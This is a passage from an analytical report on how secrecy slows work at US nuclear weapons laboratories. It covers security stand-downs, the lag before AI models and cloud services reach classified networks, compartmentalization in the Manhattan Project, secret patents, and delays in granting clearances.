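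The halt at the other sites was purely about security, and it cost far less. If Los Alamos had checked its 35,000 pieces of media at Sandia's cost per item, it would have spent about $7 million. The comparison is crude, since Los Alamos had worse records and kept its media out of use for much longer, but it suggests that counting and securing the media accounted for only a small part of the cost at Los Alamos.

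### Rare stoppages and steady losses

Spreading the cost of a stand-down over the years between stoppages makes it comparable to the time security rules take every week. If a laboratory had one stoppage as expensive as the 2004 one every ten years, the stoppages would cost about 0.8 to 1.9 percent of its spending, equivalent to every employee losing 20 to 45 minutes a week. Security rules that took two hours of each employee's week would cost 5 percent, so stoppages would have to happen every two to four years to cost as much.

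GAO's figures don't show how often to expect a stand-down. GAO described the one in 2004 as particularly extensive, but also listed several partial shutdowns at DOE laboratories between 2003 and 2005, mostly for safety reasons. Managers also have some choice over how much work to stop. Before July 2004, the head of NNSA's local office and Los Alamos managers had discussed a series of smaller stand-downs at individual facilities, but they had not agreed on a plan.

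An average also leaves out when the time is lost. A manager can plan for security to take two hours a week, but a sudden two-month loss of classified computing stops many projects at once, including those close to a deadline. However, staff can make up some of the time lost in a single interruption by working overtime for a few months, which they could not do indefinitely to offset a steady loss.

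Weak security can therefore reduce productivity too. Los Alamos officials told GAO that the laboratory had enough rules and employees knew them, but many thought safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary. A 2001 report to the laboratory's managers had found that employees saw excessive safety, security and environmental requirements as an obstacle to their science. They may have been right about some of the rules. But skipping a bar-code check saves only a few minutes, and at the rate assumed above, a procedure that took everyone ten minutes a week would be worth the time if it reliably prevented a stand-down like this one.

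It is hard to know which procedures would do that. Los Alamos reported at least three further serious safety incidents after the stand-down began, including one in which several employees breathed in radioactive contaminants after taking off their protective equipment. Months of training and thousands of recorded problems had not made everyone follow the rules.

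## How far do tools on classified systems lag behind open ones?

Even when classified machines are running normally, their users often have older tools than colleagues on open systems. This tooling lag does not appear in time sheets or in the cost of a stand-down, such as the one in 2004 that kept Los Alamos scientists off their classified machines for about two months. Laboratories rarely publish the lag for ordinary software, but AI models and cloud services have public release dates, so it can be measured in a few cases.

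### How a new tool reaches a classified machine

On an open machine, a researcher can install a software package with one command. The installer works out which other packages it needs, downloads them from a public repository and sets them up, often within a minute. On an air-gapped machine, people have to do much of this by hand:

1. Someone lists the package and everything it depends on. It may need dozens of other packages in compatible versions, and leaving one out can mean starting again.
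2. Security staff check where the code came from and what it does, because a hostile program inside the network could corrupt data or gather secrets for an insider to carry out.
3. Someone copies the approved files onto the classified network, which may have to wait until a person with the right authorization is free.
4. An administrator installs the package without internet access. Installers that download files as they run will fail, and so will commercial programs that check their license online. If the package needs a newer compiler than the machine has, the compiler has to go through the same steps first.
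5. An official approves larger changes, such as a new service for many users.
6. Cleared staff keep the tool working. If it crashes, the vendor's engineers usually can't log in to look, and someone may have to review the error log for secrets before sending it to them.

Every update repeats most of these steps, so administrators have a reason to update less often. Suppose a tool has a new version every three months, and each version takes two months to import. If the laboratory imports every version, its copy will be 3.5 months old on average, compared with 1.5 months on an open machine. If it imports only one version a year, its copy will be between 2 and 14 months old, and 8 months on average. Of the resulting 6.5-month gap with the open machine, two months come from the import process and 4.5 from updating less often. The date a tool first arrived is therefore an incomplete measure of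 how far behind its users are.

### Four months for o3

The best-documented case is an AI model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Los Alamos used Venado for open research in its first year, as the laboratories often do with new machines.

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced an agreement to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) specified "o1 or another o-series model". Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it.

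OpenAI released o3, a newer model in the series, on 16 April. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to the classified network "earlier this year". The lag was 134 days.

Scientists with classified data had to wait 134 days for a copy of o3 inside the classified network, and classification accounts for essentially all of that delay relative to scientists with unclassified data. The latter group could use o3 over the internet from around its release, and OpenAI's models were already in regular use across the national laboratories.

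A supercomputer center that wanted its own copy of o3 for unclassified work would also have had to wait. Engineers would have had to adapt the model to Venado's hardware and test it, and OpenAI would have wanted protection for the weights. Classification therefore accounts for only part of the 134 days, perhaps a small part. The public announcements give no date for the network move or the first successful run, so they do not support a more precise estimate.

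The 134 days leave out the original negotiation, because the laboratory and OpenAI had signed their agreement 76 days before o3 came out. The whole project took 210 days from the announcement of the agreement. The lag also depends on which model is counted. If Los Alamos had announced o1 on the same day in August, the lag would have been almost nine months, because OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. A slow project can therefore have a short lag if the laboratory switches to a newer model before finishing.

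The lag could also be slightly shorter than 134 days. OpenAI's chief product officer visited Los Alamos on the day of the announcement, so the laboratory may have started using the model earlier and timed the announcement for his visit.

Even the same model is less useful behind an air gap, because it can't search the web and researchers can't easily combine it with online services. The lag measures only how much later classified users got the model, so it doesn't account for these missing functions.

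### Are the lags getting shorter?

Earlier deployments took longer. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for top-secret government work, 14 months after OpenAI released the model. A Microsoft executive told Manson (2024) that no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before, which is doubtful if taken literally, because people were already running models with published weights on disconnected computers. But GPT-4's weights were secret, so the government needed the companies that held them to cooperate.

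McKay reports in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* that Microsoft had spent 18 months on the project, including an overhaul of an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. If so, the work began around November 2022, before GPT-4's public release, but finished 14 months after it.

At that point officials could only test the model. William Chappell of Microsoft would not predict when they could use it for real work, because the government controlled the approval process, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). Approval came in early 2025, when Microsoft received authorization for 26 more products in its top-secret cloud. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* reports that these included the service that runs OpenAI's models, among them the newer GPT-4o.

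| Tool and classified system | Public release | Available on the classified system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Microsoft's top-secret cloud, for testing | 14 March 2023 | 7 May 2024 | 420 days (14 months) |
| GPT-4, same cloud, approved for general use | 14 March 2023 | early 2025 | about 22–24 months |
| GPT-4o, same cloud, approved for general use | 13 May 2024 | early 2025 | about 8–10 months |
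| o3, Venado at Los Alamos | 16 April 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 134 days (over 4 months) |
| Commercial cloud services, for NNSA's nuclear weapons secrets | early 2000s onward | 30 June 2026 | about two decades |

GPT-4 was approved for general use about eight to ten months after it was installed inside the air gap, which is the best evidence of how long the fifth step can take. That wait was roughly twice as long as the whole lag for o3. Some of the time presumably went on testing and on the other products in the same batch, so paperwork was probably not the only cause.

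For AI models, the lag seems to have shrunk between 2023 and 2025. One likely reason is that Microsoft had to build its isolated service only once. After the service was approved, adding GPT-4o should have been much easier than setting up GPT-4. This does not explain the short lag on Venado, a different system and the first government machine of its kind to run OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work. However, Los Alamos already had Venado and an agreement with OpenAI when o3 came out.

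Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially since they ran on two systems with different rules. The dates also mark different events, because Microsoft announced an official authorization and Los Alamos announced that a model was running. Agencies are more likely to announce a fast deployment than a slow or failed one. A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller loss, since AI models now improve so quickly that four months can make a considerable difference.

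### NNSA's long move to the cloud

Cloud services took much longer to reach the weapons laboratories' classified systems than their open ones. A cloud provider rents out computing power and ready-made software, so a developer can start a database or a test machine in minutes instead of waiting for someone to buy and install one.

On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud with Amazon Web Services for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons secrets. It was the first cloud authorized to process such data across NNSA. NNSA expects the cloud to give the design laboratories and production plants shared tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and to host early projects from a national program that applies AI to science.

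NNSA had wanted something similar for years. Route Fifty's *Nuclear security agency pushing cloud platforms* (2019) describes a plan to start building hybrid clouds for classified applications in fiscal 2020. In an interview probably from late 2022, NNSA chief information officer James Wolff said the agency already used commercial cloud tools on its unclassified systems. GovCIO Media & Research's *Nuclear Security Administration Targets Commercial Cloud For Classified Data* described the effort to bring them to classified data as being in its very early stages.

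The 2019 plan relied on Microsoft software running at NNSA's own sites, and some of those private clouds may have opened on time, so it would be unfair to treat the period from 2020 to 2026 as a delay in one project. A comparison with other agencies is more useful. Microsoft's top-secret cloud was operating by May 2024, at least two years before NNSA's authorization. That cloud was also air-gapped, so an air gap alone can't explain why NNSA was later. Rules specific to nuclear secrets may have added time, or NNSA may have had less money and urgency.

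In its 2019 report to Congress, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, NNSA promised that cloud services would eliminate many "inefficiencies and performance degradations currently experienced by the workforce". The statement covered NNSA's computing in general, so it doesn't show that classified users were worse off, though it is consistent with the low ratings some users gave Sandia's classified network in 2012.

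Some of these problems remain. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $485 million for NNSA's information technology, 46.5 percent more than the year before, partly to replace aging infrastructure and legacy systems. It describes the Enterprise Secure Network, NNSA's main network for secret nuclear weapons information, as separate installations at each site with standard equipment and shared policies. A tool that works at Livermore may therefore need a separate installation at Los Alamos. Sandia News' *Information & Security Engineering* describes a project to give everyone on the classified network a single shared email service, which companies have been able to rent for many years.

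An agency requesting more money has a reason to emphasize how old its equipment is, but an outside auditor had already criticized the same network. Government Executive's *IG blasts management of Energy’s classified information network* (2009) reports that the Energy Department's inspector general found the project more than three years late, after nine years and at least $153 million, and that the network lacked the capacity to handle the data it was supposed to carry. The inspector general blamed poor planning and execution, which can also delay an open network.

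### Why secrecy is only part of the reason

The hardware on classified systems is often current, which suggests that classification is not the main cause of outdated tools. The technology chapter of the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) describes tests at Los Alamos of new Intel processors with faster memory. Two weapons codes ran in roughly an eighth of the time without any changes to the codes. NNSA was already installing these processors in Crossroads, a supercomputer for the weapons program.

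The committee was more worried about software. It wrote that NNSA's programming tools were diverging from the mainstream and that the laboratories urgently needed to adopt modern industrial practices and tools. Weapons programmers mostly write in C++, with additions for running calculations on many processors at once. Much of industry and university teaching has moved to languages such as Python, Java and Rust, and to machine learning software that handles parallel work automatically.

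But the committee's explanation for this had little to do with secrecy. NNSA chose C++ because its simulations need speed and its programmers want to see exactly what makes them fast or slow. The codes are also large and expensive to rewrite. The laboratories had to rewrite parts of them for graphics processors, since each manufacturer has its own programming language. An open laboratory with the same simulations would probably use much of the same software. NNSA developed many of its tools with DOE's open science laboratories, through a joint project to prepare for exascale machines.

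Classification matters more for access to the cloud. The committee concluded that public clouds were not an effective alternative for NNSA's largest simulations, and that NNSA would need private clouds for security reasons. NNSA's workload was another obstacle. Renting makes most sense for an organization whose need for computing rises and falls, but NNSA keeps its largest machines busy nearly all the time and needs them configured for unusual work.

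The committee also pointed out that the biggest cloud companies now design processors that they don't sell. Researchers doing open work can rent time on them, but weapons scientists can't use them for classified work unless the company agrees to install them in a secure facility. The companies may have little interest in agreeing, since supercomputing for weapons is a small market compared with AI, so the lag for this hardware could be indefinite.

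These are expert judgements, and the committee did not convert them into lost hours. It noted that general measures of software productivity had been hard to define. It also warned that programmers trained on cloud services might see NNSA's environment as outdated or less productive, which would make the tooling lag a hiring problem too.

### Using a tool late or building one inside

The cases with known dates all involve finished tools. OpenAI trained o3 on its own systems, with full access to its staff, data and software, and Los Alamos then received a working model. The effect on users was a delay. If every new model arrived four months late, the gap for classified users would stay at four months.

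Someone developing a new tool inside an air gap may run into the same delays again and again. Suppose a programmer can try one idea a week, and one idea in four needs an outside package that takes two weeks to arrive. If she can do nothing else while she waits, four ideas take six weeks instead of four, and she tries a third fewer ideas in a year. If she can work on something else, she loses much less. She might also stop trying ideas that need new packages, which would end the waiting, but she would miss whatever those ideas might have led to.

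A developer behind an air gap also gets less help with software bugs. To report a bug to the people who wrote a package, she may first have to reproduce it on an unclassified machine, using made-up data. If the bug appears only with the real data or at full scale, outsiders may not be able to help her.

Large software projects are still possible under these conditions. The weapons laboratories have maintained their simulation codes for decades, and those codes run on some of the fastest computers in the world. But the laboratories do much of the groundwork in the open. They have helped write public standards for C++ and parallel programming, and they use open-source libraries that programmers around the world maintain. So their success is weak evidence about how quickly a group could develop software if it had to keep all its work internal.

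AI models on classified networks fall somewhere between the two. Chappell told DefenseScoop that agencies could adjust GPT-4 with their own data and build new applications on top of it. This is development behind an air gap, but it starts from a model someone else has already trained. The lags for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 are therefore evidence of how long it takes to bring in a finished model, but very little evidence of how much longer it would take to create one there.

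## What is lost when fewer people may see the work?

Restricting who may see a project can slow it in three ways. Errors last longer because fewer people check the work. Staff who don't know what a task is for can't suggest a better way of doing it. And useful ideas fail to reach the people who need them. Someone in the next building may be able to solve a researcher's problem, but neither knows what the other is doing, so she is less likely to notice the missed help than a tool that arrives late.

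These losses can come from barriers that keep outsiders away from the work, such as clearance requirements and air gaps, or from compartmentalization, which divides insiders into groups that are not allowed to discuss their work with each other. A laboratory can have strong barriers to outsiders and almost no compartments, so evidence about one does not always apply to the other.

### Feynman's computing group

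In April 1944 Los Alamos received IBM punched-card machines, which it used to simulate how explosives would compress the core of an atomic bomb. Many of the operators were young soldiers whom the Army had picked for their technical ability, and nobody told them what the numbers meant.

The physicist Richard Feynman later took charge of the work. By his account in *Los Alamos From Below*, the group had taken nine months to finish three problems before he arrived. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission from security staff for Feynman to give the operators a lecture on what they were calculating. After the lecture, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

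Feynman recalled that after the lecture the operators began working at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs. He gave the lecture all the credit, but he also mentions other changes. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) gives most of the dates for these events.

| Change | Date | Did it depend on operators knowing the purpose? |
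|---|---|---|
| Faster multiplying machines came into use | November 1944 | No |
| Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who had stopped supervising the work | January 1945 | No |
| Feynman explained the purpose | probably April 1945 | – |
| Feynman also became acting leader of the whole IBM group | April 1945 | No |
| Operators ran up to three problems at once | April–July 1945 | Not strictly |

Archer's count of the output roughly agrees with Feynman's. Before the lecture, the group completed less than one simulation a month, compared with 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. The dates also give Feynman's explanation some support. The group completed no simulations in March, although the faster machines had arrived four months earlier and Feynman had joined about two months earlier. But the group also changed leaders in April, at about the time of the lecture, and the first bomb test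 was approaching, so people had other reasons to work harder.

Archer attributes a major part of the gain to running several problems at once. Each deck of cards went around a circuit of machines, and most of the machines were idle at any moment. Operators gave each problem a different color of card so that they could send two or three decks around together. If this tripled the output, the other changes combined would have had to triple it again. An operator can see that a machine is idle without knowing about the bomb, though someone who knows what is at stake may be more likely to do something about it.

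Running problems in parallel produced more results but did not speed up any single one. When a colleague asked for one urgent calculation within about a month, Feynman at first said it was impossible. The operators put everything else aside and found a shortcut. They had noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the neighboring cards at first, so they could rerun about ten cards around it while the full deck of 50 kept going. Knowing what the cards stood for probably helped them see this, which makes the shortcut a better example of the value of understanding than the ninefold figure.

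The lecture may therefore explain anything from a modest share of the gain to most of it. The effect is also unlikely to be as large in most classified computing today. Los Alamos had been using very able people as clerks. The Army unit that supplied many of the operators had the highest average score in the Army on its general classification test, and one operator, John Kemeny, later co-invented the programming language BASIC. Today, a Livermore physicist with a Q clearance already knows what her simulation is for. The people who might gain from a similar lecture are those who support her work without seeing it, such as a programmer who maintains a shared code but lacks the need to know how the designers use it.

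Telling the operators was also cheap. They already lived and worked inside the fence, so the laboratory only had to remove a compartment.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

Feynman also describes an error that survived because the people handling the material did not know enough to spot it. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were learning to separate uranium 235, the explosive form of uranium, and few people there knew how a bomb worked. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring the uranium 235 in a sample, but the plant staff never got it right, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see for himself. There he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant, and learned that they intended to handle the purified material the same way.

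The Army had worked out how much uranium a bomb needed and concluded the plant would never hold that much purified material. It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective. Feynman estimated that because of this, about a hundredth as much uranium in solution could start a deadly reaction. When he inspected the plant, he found that workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall, a danger Segrè had missed.

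An officer asked Feynman to give safety rules to the staff at Oak Ridge without explaining the physics. He replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them, and a colonel agreed after five minutes' thought. The engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

Feynman was sure the plant would have blown up otherwise. He was recalling this decades later, and he liked a good story, but his account clearly shows how such an error can last. The people who understood neutrons were at Los Alamos, while those who could see the tanks were at Oak Ridge, and each group was competent at its own job.

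Newcomers can also help with ordinary research. Before moving to Los Alamos, Feynman toured the project's groups in Chicago to learn about their problems. One group had been working on a problem for three months, and his suggestion solved it in half an hour. But he admitted feeling guilty about leaving the other groups without helping them, so this success is not typical of what a visitor contributes.

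### Did compartmentalization delay the bomb by 18 months?

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on nuclear chain reactions since before the project began, made a much larger claim. On 10 December 1945 he told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months, Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Szilard said American scientists should have known by the fall of 1940 that they could produce enough uranium 235 for bombs. In testimony quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, he said they missed this because "the two two's were in a different compartment". British scientists, who could talk to each other, reached the conclusion and told the US government in mid-1941. Szilard's best guess was that the bomb could have been ready by about spring 1944.

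Szilard had given a fuller explanation 21 months earlier, so he did not make it up after the war. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), his notes for a meeting with the government's head of wartime research, describes two groups at Columbia University. Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied fission, while Harold Urey worked on separating uranium 235. From the fall of 1940, secrecy rules stopped the two groups from exchanging views freely. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but did not realize that a small bomb was possible.

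This is good evidence that compartments delayed an important idea, but it doesn't support a delay of 18 months. By Szilard's own dates, the idea came about nine months late. In his notes, he blames lost time on many other things, including a lack of money until the end of 1941, scientists' lack of authority to buy materials, and four months wasted on an inadequate engineering contractor. Some of these problems arose because officials ignored scientists, which is a different problem from secrecy. Szilard also believed that freer discussion would have produced better ways of separating uranium, though he conceded that nobody could say which ones.

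Szilard supported some kinds of secrecy, and early on he had pressed other physicists to withhold their uranium results from publication. His complaint in 1944 was about limits on communication between people who were already on the project.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, thought compartmentalization had made it faster. He wanted people to concentrate on their own jobs, a rule the Nuclear Museum sums up as "Stick to your knitting!" He also said that speed came first in every security decision. He considered Oppenheimer essential and kept him over the objections of his own security officers, who were worried by Oppenheimer's past links to Communists. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as just one of many critical parts of the project. Most of the project's tens of thousands of workers were building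 and running plants, and learning bomb physics would not have helped many of them do their jobs.

The dates also support Groves, because Szilard's main example is from 1940 and 1941, before the Army took over the uranium program in 1942. Civilian committees ran the program then and had already adopted strict compartmentalization.

But the Army did extend the policy, and some of the people closest to Groves thought it went too far. In June 1943 Groves agreed with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, on what their two laboratories could tell each other. The agreement named who could exchange information, and excluded some information about reactors, weapons and schedules. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules might be too strict. The physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful elsewhere,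 and compared working under the policy to having "three hands tied behind your back".

The best argument for Groves's position comes from Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had insisted on weekly meetings for scientists to discuss the hardest problems. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Soviet espionage was more successful there than anywhere else in the project, and the Army's agents did not discover it until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, gave the Soviets a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. Tighter compartments might have limited what he could learn, but they might also have slowed the design of the bomb. The size of that delay is hard to estimate because there was no similar laboratory with stricter rules to compare with Los Alamos.

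### Limits on foreign visitors

In 1999, after allegations that China had obtained weapons secrets from the national laboratories, some people proposed a moratorium on foreign visits. DOE instead tightened its rules on visitors and issued new guidance on what unclassified information staff could share with foreigners. Intelligence services had to check the names of certain visitors. DOE hoped the checks would take no more than ten days, but they had recently been taking far longer.

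The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) argued against broad limits. In 1998 the three weapons laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors and temporary researchers, about 29 percent of them from countries the US government considered sensitive. Their staff made 5,799 official trips abroad that year. The committee estimated that 70 to 75 percent of the laboratories' work was unclassified. It pointed out that DOE's laboratories did only 1 to 2 percent of the world's research and development, so they depended on knowing about the other 98 to 99 percent.

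Weapons research draws on open work in materials, nuclear physics, computer science, fluid dynamics and lasers. Some weapons scientists also study fusion energy, where Europe and Japan had larger budgets than the United States. The committee thought the chance to do open work also helped the laboratories attract good scientists.

The 1 to 2 percent figure overstates the dependence on foreigners, because most of the world's research has nothing to do with warheads and a weapons scientist can read a foreign paper without meeting its author. By meeting foreign scientists, she can learn things that papers tend to leave out, such as which methods failed and what a group is trying now. She can also ask questions, but a detailed question can reveal the secret she is working on. So even generous rules on visitors would leave her without outside help on the most sensitive parts of her work.

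The committee recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict protection for weapon designs and manufacturing knowledge, and open exchange almost everywhere else. It compared this to a microelectronics company whose staff discuss the properties of materials with other scientists but keep the design of a chip secret. None of the studies of recent espionage that it knew of had traced losses to scientific exchange with foreigners. But the committee had not seen the classified assessments, worked quickly to influence a current debate, and spent most of its report on the benefits of openness. It did not estimate how much research would suffer if visits stopped.

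### What secret patents show

Patents offer a way to measure how secrecy affects later research. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 US patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. An order stopped the patent office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad. Orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government canceled nearly all of them when the war ended.

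Because secrecy ended on a common date, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, while one from 1945 came out within months. If secrecy stops other people from building on an invention, later patents should cite the older inventions less. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), published by a Washington technology think tank, gives the main figure from a version of Gross's study. Secret patents from 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those from 1940, which means the 1940 patents received about 13 percent fewer.

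Inventors also changed what they worked on, or at least what they patented. Gross (2023) found that companies that had received secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and that this lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. Secrecy also made it harder to turn inventions into products, but it seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

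This evidence is stronger than anyone's recollections, but it applies poorly to classified computing. An order withheld patent rights as well as information, so weaker incentives to invest may have caused some of the damage. Citations measure how much other people used an invention, not how quickly they worked. The 15 percent could also partly reflect differences between what people invented in 1940 and in 1945.

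Most importantly, the 15 percent measures what the outside world lost when it could not see an invention. The company that made the invention could still build on it. Similarly, a weapons laboratory's staff can read open research, but outsiders can't read theirs. The patent results are therefore better evidence of the loss to university scientists who never see the laboratory's methods, or to colleagues in other compartments, than of how much the laboratory's own work slows.

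### Can two laboratories check each other?

Defenders of classified research reply that criticism doesn't have to come from the public. Los Alamos alone employs thousands of people on nuclear weapons work, and Livermore is a second design laboratory. The two laboratories review each other's work. The reviewers have clearances and their own codes, and as rivals they have a reason to look hard for mistakes. An anonymous journal referee may spend less effort on a paper and never see its data.

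Archer describes a small wartime precedent, in which Feynman checked the new IBM machines by racing them against people with desk calculators. The people kept up for a couple of days before they tired. The check, which needed no outsiders, showed that the machines were giving correct results.

A second laboratory probably does supply much of the criticism that secrecy removes, especially when it looks for errors in a finished design. It helps less with errors that both laboratories share, because they rely on the same national record of past tests, work in the same small field, and can't settle a disagreement with a test explosion while the moratorium lasts. Formal review also tends to come late, whereas Feynman's suggestion in Chicago was useful because it came while the group was still stuck.

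Reviewers also can't pass on ideas that neither laboratory has. John Johnston, the Army technician who maintained the IBM machines at Los Alamos, had worked for IBM before the Army drafted him. In May 1944 he suggested a faster type of multiplier because he had seen a prototype at IBM. Los Alamos persuaded IBM to build machines that could multiply three numbers together, and two of the machines could also divide. More reviewers with access to the work would not have contributed this idea unless one of them had also worked at IBM.

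Two laboratories also cost more than one. Some of the extra expense is due to secrecy, because the government pays a second laboratory for criticism that a university group gets largely for free from competitors around the world. But a government might want two independent teams for nuclear weapons even if none of the work were secret.

### How many people are enough?

None of these sources gives a minimum size for a research community. The wartime cases suggest that a small group able to combine its knowledge may do better than a larger one that can't. Szilard wrote that "a handful" of British physicists saw the possibility of a small bomb while the divided American groups missed it.

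Yet Szilard also argued for informing "sufficiently large" groups, because nobody can tell in advance who will have the important idea. A simple calculation shows why the benefit of informing more people depends on the problem. Suppose each person who sees the work has the same independent chance of spotting a flaw or an improvement.

| People who see the work | Chance that someone spots it, if 1 person in 100 would | Chance if 1 in 10,000 would |
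|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 26% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If one person in 100 would notice a flaw, a few hundred informed people are almost as likely to catch it as the whole world. A laboratory with thousands of cleared staff would therefore lose little by excluding outsiders, but it could lose a lot by dividing its staff into compartments of ten. Excluding outsiders matters much more when an insight requires such a rare combination of knowledge that even 3,000 people would usually miss it.

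Real people are less independent than this. Staff with the same training and the same managers tend to make the same mistakes, so 3,000 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent people. Some will also notice a problem and keep quiet. When Niels Bohr visited Los Alamos, he asked to talk to Feynman, then a junior scientist, before he met the senior ones. Bohr's son explained that Feynman was the only person there who would tell Bohr when an idea was crazy.

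## Does classified work make computing researchers harder to hire and keep?

A laboratory that can't get help from outsiders depends heavily on the people it hires. The National Academies committee that studied NNSA's computing in 2023 concluded that the weapons laboratories have serious trouble recruiting and keeping staff. Of the causes it named, only the limits on foreign recruits are obviously connected to secrecy.

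### What worried the committee

Few US citizens do graduate study in technical subjects, and those who study computing increasingly specialize in areas that aren't needed for weapons codes. Between 2010 and 2019, the share of new US computer science PhDs who specialized in AI rose from 14.2 to 23 percent, while scientific computing, software engineering, programming languages and computer architecture all declined. A growing fraction of the PhDs went to international students, who can't get a Q clearance unless they become citizens.

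The committee wrote that the United States had "benefited enormously" from foreign talent in national security work, but that the laboratories faced growing barriers to foreign collaborators, visitors and employees. It warned that too much caution could lead laboratories to miss the best candidate for a job. The rules it cites come from DOE rather than NNSA, so open DOE laboratories probably face some of the same barriers.

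New staff also take a long time to become fully useful. The committee attributed this to the clearance process and the need for expertise in several disciplines, but did not say how much of the delay came from each. The two delays may overlap, because a programmer can learn some of the physics while waiting for clearance.

The committee said that to keep their staff, the laboratories need to reduce distractions, uncertain funding and administrative burdens, and give people time for creative thinking. It also recommended an "efficient and modern, yet secure environment". This suggests that the lost time and outdated tools of classified work may also cause people to leave, though the committee did not estimate how many.

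### How long does a Q clearance take?

A Q clearance is roughly equivalent to the Top Secret clearance that other agencies use, and government statistics count the two together. Initial Top Secret cases for DOE contractors, who include the weapons laboratories' staff, took an average of 187 days in one month of 2025 and 153 days in another, according to slides in the minutes of NISPPAC (2026). NISPPAC is a committee where federal agencies and contractors discuss security rules. The averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

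The wait for a clearance has varied widely. In early 2018 it averaged 385 days, according to ClearanceJobs (2018), a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Secret Clearance Processing Times Hit Lowest Number This Year* (2022) put it at 105 days by early 2022, and the site reported between 144 and 174 days for fiscal 2024. In 2018 the investigation phase alone took 344 days, when investigators had a large backlog. Secrecy requires an investigation but not such a long queue, so much of the longest wait was avoidable.

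People whose work involves less sensitive secrets can start sooner. The L clearance they need took 96 days in early 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025).

Clearance denials are probably a small part of the hiring problem. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. However, his office handles defense contractors rather than DOE contractors, and people who expect to fail may never apply.

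Staff who already have a clearance now face fewer repeat investigations. DOE used to reinvestigate people on a fixed schedule, but now does so only when it can't resolve an alert from its continuous checks or something an employee has reported. Completed Top Secret reinvestigations of DOE contractors fell from 307 in the first quarter of 2025 to 44 in the fourth.

### What the wait costs

A new employee can do open work while she waits. At Livermore, for example, she could develop a physics model on the open facility's machines, test code on invented problems or learn the programming tools that the weapons codes share with open science. There is probably plenty of it, since most of the weapons laboratories' work in 1999 was unclassified. But she can't run the warhead problem, study the old test data or join the meetings where her colleagues discuss them.

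If she waits six months and stays for four years, she spends 12.5 percent of her time at the laboratory on restricted duties. The program loses less than that if her open work is useful. If her open work is worth half as much to the program as the classified work would have been, the loss is equivalent to 6.25 percent of her time. If it is worth 80 percent as much, the loss is 2.5 percent.

Most staff probably stay longer than four years. About 8 percent of NNSA contractors' staff left in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). In a workforce of constant size, that rate implies an average stay of 12.5 years. The table shows how much of each stay the wait would take up.

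| Period | Average wait for initial Top Secret or Q clearance | Share of a 4-year stay | Share of a 12.5-year stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 385 days | 26% | 8% |
| Early 2022 | 105 days | 7% | 2% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 144–174 days | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Two months of 2025 | 153 and 187 days | 10% and 13% | 3% and 4% |

At recent speeds, a laboratory therefore loses at most about 4 percent of a typical cleared employee's working time to the wait for clearances, and probably much less. The wait matters more for a growing program, which has a larger share of new people, and for a project that needs a specialist this month.

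The wait for a clearance also affects short visits. The Computational Science Graduate Fellowship, a DOE program that trains PhD students in scientific computing, requires each fellow to spend 12 weeks at a national laboratory. Even in early 2022, a Q clearance took longer than that. Unless the laboratory applied for the clearance well in advance, a fellow at Livermore would see only unclassified work before deciding whether to take a job there.

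### Polygraph tests

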